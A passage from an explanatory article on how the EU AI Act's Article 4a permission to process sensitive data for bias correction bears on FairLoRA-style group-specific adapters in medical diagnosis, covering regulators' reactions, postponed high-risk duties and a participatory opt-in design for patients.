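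*Article 4a*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows organizations to process sensitive data to find and correct bias only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. Other parties may not access the sensitive data, and the organization must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article doesn't oblige organizations other than providers of high-risk systems to look for bias. Its list of sensitive data includes ethnic origin and health but not sex, age or language, so adapters for groups defined by sex, age or language might not need this permission.

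These conditions are easier to meet in training than in diagnosis. A developer could use race to train group-specific adapters and then delete the labels, but FairLoRA normally needs the patient's race every time it runs. A hospital would need another legal basis for using race this way, or would have to show that the bias still needs correcting. FairLoRA's results could make strict necessity hard to prove, because replacing each patient's race with each group's share of the population barely changed AUC.

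The amendment was controversial. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked for the permission to stay clearly limited and to apply only where strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" test, but EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, still says the changes weaken or complicate the safeguards for sensitive data. The amendment also postpones the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. Developers may therefore use sensitive data to correct bias before the Act requires many of them to correct it.

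#### Letting patients choose

*Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) proposes letting people decide at prediction time whether to report their group. Those who decline get the generic model's prediction. To do this with group-specific adapters, a hospital would need to keep a good pooled adapter alongside the separate ones and tell patients how much more accurate their diagnosis is likely to be if they disclose their group. The hospital might not know this for a group as small as the Spanish speakers in the eye dataset.
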